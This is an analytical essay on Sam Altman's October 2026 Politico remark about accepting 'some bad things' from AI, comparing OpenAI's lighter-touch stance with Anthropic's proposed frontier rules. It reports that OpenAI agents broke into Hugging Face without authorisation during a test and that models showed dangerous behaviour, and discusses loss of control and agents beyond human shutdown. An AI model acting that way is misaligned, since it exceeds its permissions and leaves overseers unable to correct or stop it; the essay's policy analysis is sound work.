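# Sam Altman's October 2026 remark that the world should accept some bad things from AI

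## The interview and the weeks before it

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. On 4 October 2026 the news organisation Politico published an interview in which he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency, meaning roughly their power to use AI and shape their own future with it. He excluded catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control to AI. Headlines over the next two days reported the remark without this exception, though most of the articles included it.

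Altman made the remark in answer to a question about Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026), a report for The American Bazaar, describes Anthropic as a long-standing proponent of AI regulation and Altman as preferring a lighter approach. By the autumn of 2026 that contrast had blurred. Altman had just backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, so it was natural to ask what still divided the two men.

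Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter at Politico, conducted the interview. He joined Politico from the National Journal in January 2022, according to *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor “Morning Tech” newsletter* (Ahmed, 2022). He is now one of four journalists who write the newsletter at the centre of Decoded, Politico's new technology policy venture. In mid-September, *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) reported that Politico planned to have nearly 50 journalists in several capitals, a series of conferences, and a daily newsletter from Monday 5 October. The Altman interview was part of the first edition but went online a day early, and *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) quoted it on the trade site SiliconANGLE that Sunday. Politico also released the conversation as a podcast.

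No outlet gives a recording date. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web, reports that the conversation covered the safety pact that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September, so Bordelon and Altman most likely spoke in the five days before publication.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Misuse is the harm people do by deliberately using AI for bad ends, such as scams and hacking. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A scammer who uses a chatbot to defraud people is misusing it, but its operators have not lost control of it. Catastrophic risk, which Altman refused to accept, is the risk of harm on a very large scale, though laws and company policies set different thresholds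 for it.

### July to October 2026

The interview followed a bad summer for OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Fortune's report on the interview, opens with the fact that OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack in those months. The main events, in order:

- July: OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
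- By 18 August: OpenAI says that it paused training for two weeks after the break-in, and announces new security protocols.
- 2 September: Altman tells Axios (2026) that the next generation of models will be "sobering for everybody".
- By 13 September: Amodei publishes an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and Altman backs it the same day.
- 15 September: In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace.
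- 29 September: AI executives sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signs for the company.
- Around the turn of the month: OpenAI announces that it has paused development of its frontier models.
- 4 October: Politico publishes the interview.
- 5 October: The New York City Council is due to hear four AI companies, OpenAI among them, testify under oath on AI safety.

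OpenAI announced two separate pauses. The first, in August, concerned the response to Hugging Face. Altman discussed that episode in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, where he explained why the company had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run. The second came after OpenAI's next-generation model had shown too many signs of dangerous behaviour, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. Writing for Futurism on 5 October, Tangermann says only that OpenAI announced this pause in the previous week, so it is unclear whether the announcement came before or after the accord and the recording of the interview.

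Altman's public statements in these weeks were mostly warnings. In another interview with Fortune, Sunil reports, he called it unacceptable to take a one-in-ten chance that AI kills people by the end of the decade, and said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. With Bordelon, he talked about the lesser harms he would tolerate.

### The remarks in order

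Only one of Bordelon's questions appears in the coverage, and reporters give three versions of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Bordelon asked where Altman and OpenAI differed from Anthropic and Amodei on new AI rules. Sunil writes that he asked about a difference in worldview. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026), he asked about the two companies' approaches to AI safety. The differences matter because a willingness to accept harm is much more sweeping as the summary of a worldview than as a position on legislation.

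Altman answered that there was "a lot of daylight". In the remark that made the headlines, he said OpenAI believes the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of the technology and "people having the agency".

He tied this to regulation, saying that OpenAI's "lighter touch" stance involves accepting that some bad things are going to happen "as society figures out the resilience". He uses "lighter touch" to mean rules that leave AI widely available and tolerate some misuse. Resilience is society's ability to absorb, repair and learn to prevent harm from a technology already in use. By saying "as", he puts the harm before the learning, or at least alongside it.

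He went on to say he would refuse a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, no misuse of the technology and "zero scams", because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. In the quoted sentence, Altman did not say what the guarantee would require in return. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in a paraphrase that the alternative to tolerating some bad uses could be to restrict access severely, which Altman also rejected.

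The most extreme restriction Altman discussed was leaving AI to a "single lab in San Francisco". He said that he understood, but did not share, the view of people who think AI is so powerful and dangerous that one lab should keep it, make sure nothing bad happens and "dole out the benefits". Wheatley, who quotes the passage at greatest length, reports that he called this a "completely unacceptable trade-off". Altman did not name Anthropic there, and OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, but the remark came in an answer about Anthropic, and few listeners would have thought of another lab. According to Stanciuc, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. That reply addresses the charge of restricting AI too widely, but not the idea of a single owner, which Altman had in any case attributed to unnamed people.

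He also said that things could go "horribly wrong" through excessive restriction, because it would shut people out of the power and benefits they ought to have. He therefore proposed a general rule: "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", in exchange for the benefits and for liberty and agency. He excluded "the really catastrophic risk" and gave the example of "a serious loss of control to AI", which Sunil and TechSpot both quote.

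This order is a reconstruction. Wheatley's quotation goes directly from "daylight" to the single-lab passage, while TechSpot's goes directly from the same word to the "bad things" sentence, so at least one of them left out words in between. None of the reports includes any follow-up questions Bordelon may have asked, so Altman may have volunteered the exclusion of catastrophic risk, or Bordelon may have pressed him for it. Sunil writes only that Altman "later added" it.

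### How the printed versions differ

The best-known sentence has been published in a short and a longer form. Fortune, The American Bazaar and The Next Web all begin it at "We believe", with a capital letter, as though Altman had started there. TechSpot's version includes the words before "we believe", in which he calls this belief "one of the differences" between OpenAI and "some of the stricter AI safety people".

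The extra words change whom Altman is contrasting with OpenAI. The short form appears under a question about Anthropic, so it reads as a direct claim that OpenAI would accept some bad things and Anthropic would not. Tangermann reads it that way and presents the willingness to accept harm as what sets OpenAI apart from its competitors, especially Anthropic. In the longer form, Altman is talking about a looser group that may or may not include Amodei, and about one difference among several. He was still answering a question about Anthropic, so the company remains relevant to the remark. But anyone who uses the quotation to show that Anthropic demands a world without AI harms is relying on the short form.

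Only TechSpot prints the longer version, which is a reason to question it. The same article also places remarks about Elon Musk being a "bully" in the Decoded interview, but *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'* (Welch, 2026), published by TheWrap, makes clear that they come from a conversation with Vanity Fair. The odd phrase may also have come from elsewhere. Still, the longer version is probably the more faithful one, because it contains the shorter sentence word for word, as one would expect if the other outlets had trimmed the opening.

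Accounts of the refused trade vary less. Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps the hesitations of speech, including several uses of "like", while Wheatley and Tangermann remove them without changing the meaning. Altman spoke of a promise that "we" would make sure there were no major hacks. TechSpot's paraphrase takes "we" to mean OpenAI, but it could as easily mean the industry, or society acting through its laws.

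The headlines depart further from Altman's words. The headline on Stanciuc's article for The Next Web puts "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, although Altman's quoted sentence contains neither "harm" nor "from AI". The article itself quotes the sentence correctly and adds that The Next Web had not seen the full interview. Altman had made a recommendation, but Fortune's headline changed "should" to "has to" and Futurism's described the world as "going to have to suffer", so both presented it as a necessity.

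### What Altman did and did not claim

He also made a forecast in the sentence about resilience, where he said bad things "are going to happen". That is a separate claim from his recommendation to accept them. Someone could agree that AI-assisted scams are coming and still deny that anyone should accept them, or accept them in principle while expecting good rules to prevent most of them. Altman holds both views and moves freely between them, which is part of why listeners understood him differently.

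His claim about the balance of good and bad is an opinion about the future. "Orders of magnitude" literally means at least a hundredfold, but he introduced the claim with "I think" and the reports give no figures to support it. The claim also concerns totals, and he did not say that the people who suffer the bad things would be the same people who enjoy the good ones.

Altman also did not argue for leaving AI unregulated. Wheatley reports that he supports tough regulation in some areas, and he disagreed with Amodei about how heavy the rules should be. He did not say that OpenAI should escape responsibility when its products cause harm, or specify who has the authority to accept a risk. The subject of his famous sentence is "the world". The bounded-risks formula is an imperative with no stated subject, and Quiroz-Gutierrez introduces it as advice to AI developers, a much smaller group.

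It is unclear whether Altman's remark covers the kind of incident that had occurred repeatedly over the summer. Tangermann takes him to be asking for a pass for the industry while its models keep breaking into government systems. Altman did not say that, but his words give the reading some support, since "major hacks" were among the things he would not give up access to prevent, and OpenAI's own agents had recently committed one. However, he justified his position by referring to what "people will do" with AI, good and bad, which suggests he meant misuse by people. Agents that break into another company's systems without being told to are closer to a loss of control. He excluded loss of control from what the world should accept only where it is "serious", and no account of the interview has him explaining how serious it would have to be.

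## Altman's argument for accepting some harm

Altman's remarks to Bordelon add up to an argument, though he never set it out in order and the press quoted it in pieces. In the version that does him most credit, the steps are:

1. As long as AI is widely available, some people will misuse it, and no company or government can bring that misuse to zero.
2. Only a severe restriction of access could bring it to zero.
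3. People who have the technology will do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad.
4. Shutting people out is itself a way for AI to go "horribly wrong".
5. Society builds resilience by meeting limited harms and learning from them.

He concludes that the world should accept bounded risks, meaning risks that are limited and that we understand, and refuse catastrophic ones.

Altman made the claims about good outweighing bad and about shutting people out in nearly these words. The claim that nobody can prevent all misuse comes from a paraphrase by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The idea about resilience rests on half a sentence, that bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". He may have been talking only about timing, but his earlier interviews make it more likely that he was also making a claim about how society learns.

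### Misuse and access

Misuse will never reach zero. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a piece of software may own the software or may want to break into it, and the developer often sees only the request. A filter strict enough to stop every fraudulent letter would also stop many honest ones. And a developer can filter only its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines. Virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In a Vanity Fair interview that Sunil cites, Altman warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open-source models.

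For the same reason, even a severe restriction would probably not work. Restricting access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would leave the downloadable ones available, and a lab with a monopoly would still face risks from its own models. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased OpenAI model during a test, so one of the year's best-known AI hacks came from a system that no customer could use. Altman could use this to support his argument, because if even total restriction cannot deliver the guarantee, the trade he refuses is worse than it looks. But the break-in gave the public no access to anything, so it does not fit his account of the bad things as something to accept in exchange for public benefits and agency.

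### What a favourable balance can justify

If Altman's forecast about good and bad is right by a wide margin, AI might do 1,000 units of good for every 10 of harm (the figures are invented). A ban that removed both would leave the world 990 units worse off, which is an excellent reason to refuse a ban. But a rule that prevented 5 units of harm and 2 units of good would leave the world 3 units better off, even if AI did a million units of good. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much harm and good that rule prevents, rather than on the totals for AI as a whole.

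Altman's case for wide access also depends on the kind of benefit. He told Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that AI would transform materials science, biotechnology and energy, and would eventually make all diseases curable. But patients can take a drug without access to the model used to discover it. A lab that kept its model private could still license the drug, which is presumably the kind of thing Altman's unnamed opponents would mean by doling out the benefits. Other benefits do require wide access. In August he told the podcaster David Senra to expect the "greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", and those people need to use the models themselves. Only this second kind of benefit counts fully against restricting access, so the case for wide access is weaker than the case for AI as a whole, though Altman did not estimate by how much.

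Altman's comparison of good and bad users also covers only what "people will do". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had published a memo about agents that have no users. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not be stored in any single place where a human could shut them down. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* quotes Ball's prediction that such agents could commit acts that "will one day be considered crimes". If Ball is right, some of the harm will fall outside that comparison.

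### AI in too few hands

The claim that shutting people out could go "horribly wrong" is the strongest part of Altman's case. Without it, the only drawback of a severe restriction is that the world misses some benefits, and a cautious person might happily wait longer for them. If restriction can itself lead to disaster, a cautious person has reasons to oppose it as well as to support it.

He had made this case at more length to Senra, in an interview released on 23 August. He worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that everyone else would lose their say in how it changes society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also worried that AI could escape human control, and he thought fear of this could concentrate power. He said people who are very nervous about the risks feel a need to protect the world and so conclude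 that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, but that reading doesn't settle whether Anthropic's proposals would leave AI with a single lab.

Altman has kept to this position since. On Raj Shamani's podcast, which TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covered in November, he said AI could go badly wrong if humanity cedes the future to far more capable systems, or if "one person or company or country gets way too powerful".

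Access to a model is different from control over it, which weakens Altman's argument. A ChatGPT subscriber can use the model but has no say in how OpenAI trains it, what it refuses to do or when the company withdraws it. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed. A few companies could therefore sell access to everyone and still hold the kind of power Altman warns about. SiliconANGLE interprets his remarks to Senra as saying that social choices should steer AI, rather than the wishes of some companies. Legislation is the most familiar way for a society to make such choices. So the danger of concentrated power is a good reason to oppose a monopoly, but it is not obviously a reason to prefer lighter-touch regulation to strict rules that bind every lab. Altman could answer that strict rules favour the companies rich enough to comply with them and so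 could accidentally produce a monopoly. That reply is serious, but it would need evidence about particular rules.

### How society is supposed to adapt

"Society and the model will evolve together," Altman told Senra. He said that when GPT-4 arrived in 2023, he had expected much more disruption very quickly, especially for software businesses. He now thinks he was wrong because he assumed organisations would reinvent themselves almost as fast as the models improved. In practice, they first had to change their software, data access and compliance processes, and think about budgets, staff and customers. He has come to welcome the delay, which he expects to make the transition "smoother and slower". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him in the same conversation as saying that society's "built-in inertia" is probably a good feature.

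This is a plausible account of how an economy absorbs a useful tool, but I doubt it applies to misuse. A bank may need months to approve a new fraud detector, while a fraudster can change tactics in an afternoon, so inertia probably slows defenders more than attackers. Society learns from a harm only if the victims notice it and someone traces the cause and fixes it before a worse version happens. Scams often meet those conditions, but a hidden flaw that attackers can exploit in thousands of systems at once may not.

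Altman would presumably answer that he accepts only bounded risks, and that a harm that grows faster than people can repair it is not bounded. That is fair, but someone then has to distinguish bounded risks from unbounded ones before the harm occurs.

### Whether the conclusion follows

If the five claims are true, the proposal to guarantee zero misuse by shutting nearly everyone out fails. Altman attributed something close to that proposal to people he did not name. But he was explaining OpenAI's position on regulation, and the choice he presents between zero misuse and open access leaves out most of the rules a legislature might consider. A legislature could require companies to test models before release, report serious incidents, check the identity of people who want the most dangerous capabilities, or pay for damage. None of these measures promises zero misuse or requires limiting AI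 to a single lab, so someone could accept all five claims and still support every measure.

In Altman's defense, he stressed that he was not arguing for a free-for-all, Wheatley writes, and he supports tough regulation in some areas. In August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI backed one such law in California, which requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for mitigating catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. The company also asked for the law to be extended to cover the monitoring of models during their development. So Altman plainly knows that there are options in between, and he may have presented a stark choice in the interview only to show that zero harm is the wrong target.

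I think this reply only partly succeeds. The California requirements deal with catastrophic risk and loss of control, which Altman already refuses to accept. The harms he wants the world to tolerate are scams, ordinary hacks and other misuse, and the reports of the interview mention no rule he would support against them.

OpenAI has considered intermediate measures for everyday harms. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on an interview Altman gave Tucker Carlson after parents sued the company over their teenage son's suicide. Altman said OpenAI was exploring whether to call the authorities when a minor talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. He also said it should treat adult users "like adults". Such a policy falls well short of guaranteeing zero harm, and it does not shut anyone out. Altman's argument is therefore no reason to reject intermediate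 measures. It remains open whether the law should require them or companies should decide for themselves.

One problem with the argument is that "accept" has two meanings. It can mean tolerating the harm that remains after taking precautions, as governments do with road deaths after imposing speed limits, driving tests and car safety standards. Almost everyone accepts some bad things from every useful technology in this sense, which makes Altman's sentence close to a truism. But accepting a harm can also mean forgoing an available precaution. "Lighter touch" suggests this second meaning, since the rules have to be lighter than something. That claim is much more contentious, and the truism doesn't support it.

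### From staged releases to "some bad things"

Much of the argument comes from iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing models in stages so that society can adapt and the company can learn from how people use them. An early example was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Altman publicly warned against releasing the full model, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI released progressively larger versions that year.

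By the time Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, iterative deployment had critics. Fortune (2023) described it as an attempt to learn about safety largely by releasing products and seeing how people used and abused them. The article pointed out that society does not let drug or car companies do this, and asked whether AI companies should be allowed to. Drug regulators do accept side effects, but they first require trials to identify the main ones. Under iterative deployment, a company expects to discover some of them after release.

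This is hard to reconcile with Altman's advice to "accept risks that we understand". If a company comes to understand a risk by releasing the model, nobody fully understands that risk when the model is released. A staged release partly solves this, because the company can learn from a few users before widening access. But that works only if the early stages are safe, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release.

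At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman was already arguing that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, though he conceded that there were many ways it "could go wrong", according to Government Technology's *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*. He said AI might, for example, end poverty, but that people would first have to "manage the risk". He was pressing for more regulation at the time, and a month earlier he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

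Altman's main ideas were all in place before October 2026, but that month he added a frank acknowledgement of the harm they would involve. In 2023 he had talked about managing risk. Speaking to Bordelon, he named hacks and scams, said that some bad things were going to happen, and turned down a hypothetical guarantee against them. He also used this willingness to accept harm to explain a regulatory stance, and cited it as a difference from a rival. By then OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the "bad things" no longer sounded hypothetical.

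### September's warnings

Sunil reports that Fortune called the Politico remarks a "tone shift" because Altman had sounded more cautious in his interview with Shontell. The publication dates make the shift look more abrupt than it was. Shontell interviewed him on 11 September, about three weeks before the Politico interview appeared, but Fortune didn't publish her article about it until 5 October, the day after Politico's piece, so many readers will have read both interviews at almost the same time.

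Altman's September statements were grave. On 2 September he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on alignment and safety would from then on set OpenAI's pace. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Fortune's summary of the conversation adds that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a reasoned demonstration that people can control and monitor the model and that it acts in line with human intent. He also said that no lab had solved alignment, and that he got nervous about rumours of people who thought they had solved it well enough to carry on training because "their model is a nice guy".

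In that interview, Altman said of AI's potential that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there". This seems to directly contradict his October remark, three weeks later, that the world should accept some bad things. The two statements are compatible only if "harm's way" refers to catastrophe, and it probably does, because Shontell was asking about human extinction and whether anyone can control superintelligence. Altman also refused catastrophic risk in the October interview, where Bordelon was asking how OpenAI differed from Anthropic.

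Altman also sounded optimistic at times in September. In the same conversation with Axios, he said "it has all gone quite well so far" and that he did not want to be "too doomer". That week he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out that four days after the warning about unknown waters, he told would-be founders that the "space of viability has increased dramatically". In August, before any of these warnings, he had complained to Senra about trading liberty for safety. ThePrint reports that he also told TIME that month that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

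Altman's apparent shift is better explained as a change of emphasis than a change of view, because he had publicly stated both halves of his position by August. The questions he was answering explain much of the difference. A real change of view would still be in character. The Decoder reports that he has defended his shifting commitments by saying he works in a field "where things change extremely quickly".

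If we are in unknown waters, it is still hard to say which risks we understand. The most natural way to reconcile the two statements is to apply them to different models. Altman told Shontell that Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, does not pose an existential danger, and his gravest warnings were about future models. On that reading, OpenAI would keep today's models widely available, tolerate some misuse of them, and hold back the next generation until it can make a safety case. This policy is coherent, but it is not obvious how the summer's break-ins fit into it. Altman resisted describing them to Shontell as a total loss of control, but he did not treat them as an acceptable harm either, saying, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen."

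## What Anthropic proposes and how OpenAI's policy differs

Altman described the opposing view as a wish to leave AI with one lab. Anthropic's actual proposals had been public since June 2026, in two documents. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the reasons and an outline. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside it, gives the details and is close to drafting notes for a bill. The two documents do not match perfectly, and the framework is milder.

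### Why Amodei wants more than disclosure

Amodei accepts much of the usual case against regulation. Rules can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, he writes, and regulators often lack the information they need. He used to think these objections were close to decisive for AI. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that models might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or misbehave dangerously on their own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the compliance work.

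So the company asked only for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Amodei says he now wants binding rules because the risks have arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to hack software. He thinks biological risks may soon follow and that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind".

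Amodei's argument relies heavily on one model, Mythos, which his own company made. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports Amodei's claim that dangerous abilities can arrive early, but gives less support to his statement that Mythos "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The break-ins of the following months, which he could not have cited in June, are probably better evidence for his argument.

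His model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. He argues that aircraft, like cars and drugs, are essential to the economy and can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. Frontier models should therefore undergo technical tests and audits, and the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He thinks AI may later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and then need harsher rules, but he does not ask for those yet.

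### Who is covered, who tests and what triggers a block

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer has obligations only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model above the training threshold but earned $50 million and spent $300 million would have no obligations.

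The obligations concern biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these dangers worse. They do not cover scams or most of the everyday harms people associate with chatbots.

The developer tests its own models and publishes a summary of the results, together with a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it must also start engaging an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator sees the unredacted risk report, gets access to the most capable models and may publish criticism. Amodei would accept either a government agency in this role or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic concedes that the supply of such evaluators is not yet mature, and that companies may look for the most lenient one. It suggests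 that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

A government agency could take action against a developer in any of these situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation finds that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards in place.

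The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

This is much less than the aviation comparison suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but the framework does not require a general licence to release a model, and it does not expressly make every release wait for an outside evaluation. Most of the triggers concern reporting and the conduct of the evaluation. Anthropic also offers legislators a safeguard that would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If they adopted it, the agency could have no grounds to act when the developer was optimistic and the evaluator lenient.

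Amodei treats the blocking power as a requirement in his essay, but Anthropic's framework lists it under "possible approaches" and adds that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". Altman used almost the same phrase four months later to describe what set OpenAI apart.

### The single lab in San Francisco

Neither document would give AI to one lab. The framework would hold all models of equal capability to the same standards and forbid the agency from favouring or punishing a developer for unrelated reasons. Amodei shares Altman's worry about concentrated power, and writes that advanced AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. This proposal is hard to reconcile with a plan to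 dole out the benefits. He also wants drug regulators to prepare for faster approvals, because in medicine he worries more about delay than about missed risks.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told Politico its rules would apply only to frontier models. The rules would cover only frontier companies, but a large developer's model could stay within them for years after it stopped being one of the most capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so OpenAI had already passed the framework's computing threshold in 2023. Anthropic would limit the effect on older models by requiring new documentation mainly when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has weaker safeguards, and it expects an agency to review the criteria every year.

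A power to block releases could still indirectly produce something like the situation Altman described. If the ban covered only outside customers, the lab could keep using the model for its own research while nobody else had it. Anthropic proposes requiring companies to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones. The government would then know about these models, but reporting would not give others the models' benefits. A legislature that took Altman's concern seriously would need to say whether a ban on deployment also covers use inside the company.

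### What Anthropic did with Mythos

Altman could find better evidence in Anthropic's conduct than in its proposals. In April 2026 the San Francisco company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. The company alone decided that the model was too dangerous for the public and chose who could use it.

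The restriction was partial and temporary. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was giving access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A week later it released a model of the same class to the public, so general access took about two months. That model had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Anthropic still limits some access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

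It is unclear what Altman's principle would have required in April. He advises the world to accept risks that we understand, and few people outside Anthropic could yet have understood the risks of Mythos. A general release would have given Mythos to attackers and defenders on the same day, and defenders need time to install repairs. OpenAI itself favours giving defenders an advantage, and it too has named preferred recipients. On 15 July, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that he wanted capable models to reach government, critical infrastructure, allies and "trusted partners".

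Like Anthropic, OpenAI has held back work on a model because of what the model might do. In August, it paused some internal work on Astra after concluding that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic drew up the list of Mythos recipients itself and answered to nobody for it, which is the troubling part of the episode. Altman can fairly point to that, but it is equally a reason to want a public regulator, since Amodei's proposal would take some of the decision away from companies like Anthropic.

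### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture, meaning to shape the rules to suit itself. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The reasoning is that established companies can afford to comply with strict rules that newcomers cannot.

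In a public statement that month, Amodei replied that California's new AI safety law, which Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no interest in harming them.

The thresholds are the best evidence for his side. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. By June 2026 the company had settled on $500 million, which exempts more firms. Raising the cutoff would be a poor way to burden small rivals, since the rules would bind only Anthropic and a few competitors that can afford lawyers.

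A narrower version of the charge still holds, because the strictest remedy in the framework would suit Anthropic's business better than that of a rival with open weights. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so it can withdraw or restrict them when a regulator orders it to, while a large developer that publishes its weights cannot. Lehane (2026) takes up this point for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post of 9 September, warning that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI also keeps its best models closed, so it is not simply defending its own product.

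The accusation applies about equally to OpenAI. When the company asked California for tougher rules in August, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could become a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had used the same argument against state requirements, writing to California's governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction. A rule can benefit both the public and the company that asked for it, so evidence about motives does little to settle whether the rule is good.

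Companies can also influence policy by meeting with officials. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. At the state level, the think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and matched what the industry was already doing. This suggests that large developers have influenced AI law mainly by keeping it close to their existing practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done well at this.

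### California and the other states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first law of its kind in the United States. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they protect their models from theft. They must generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, but it does not allow the state to stop a release.

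Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. He admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release. Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2025, OpenAI warned Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane's September post lists SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", though OpenAI supported it only after it became law. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, called a similar claim "a little funny".

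On 21 August 2026, though, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, the law it had resisted, to models still in development, and to require stronger cybersecurity for those models. The July break-in at Hugging Face, by models OpenAI was still testing, had not triggered the law's disclosure rules, but OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

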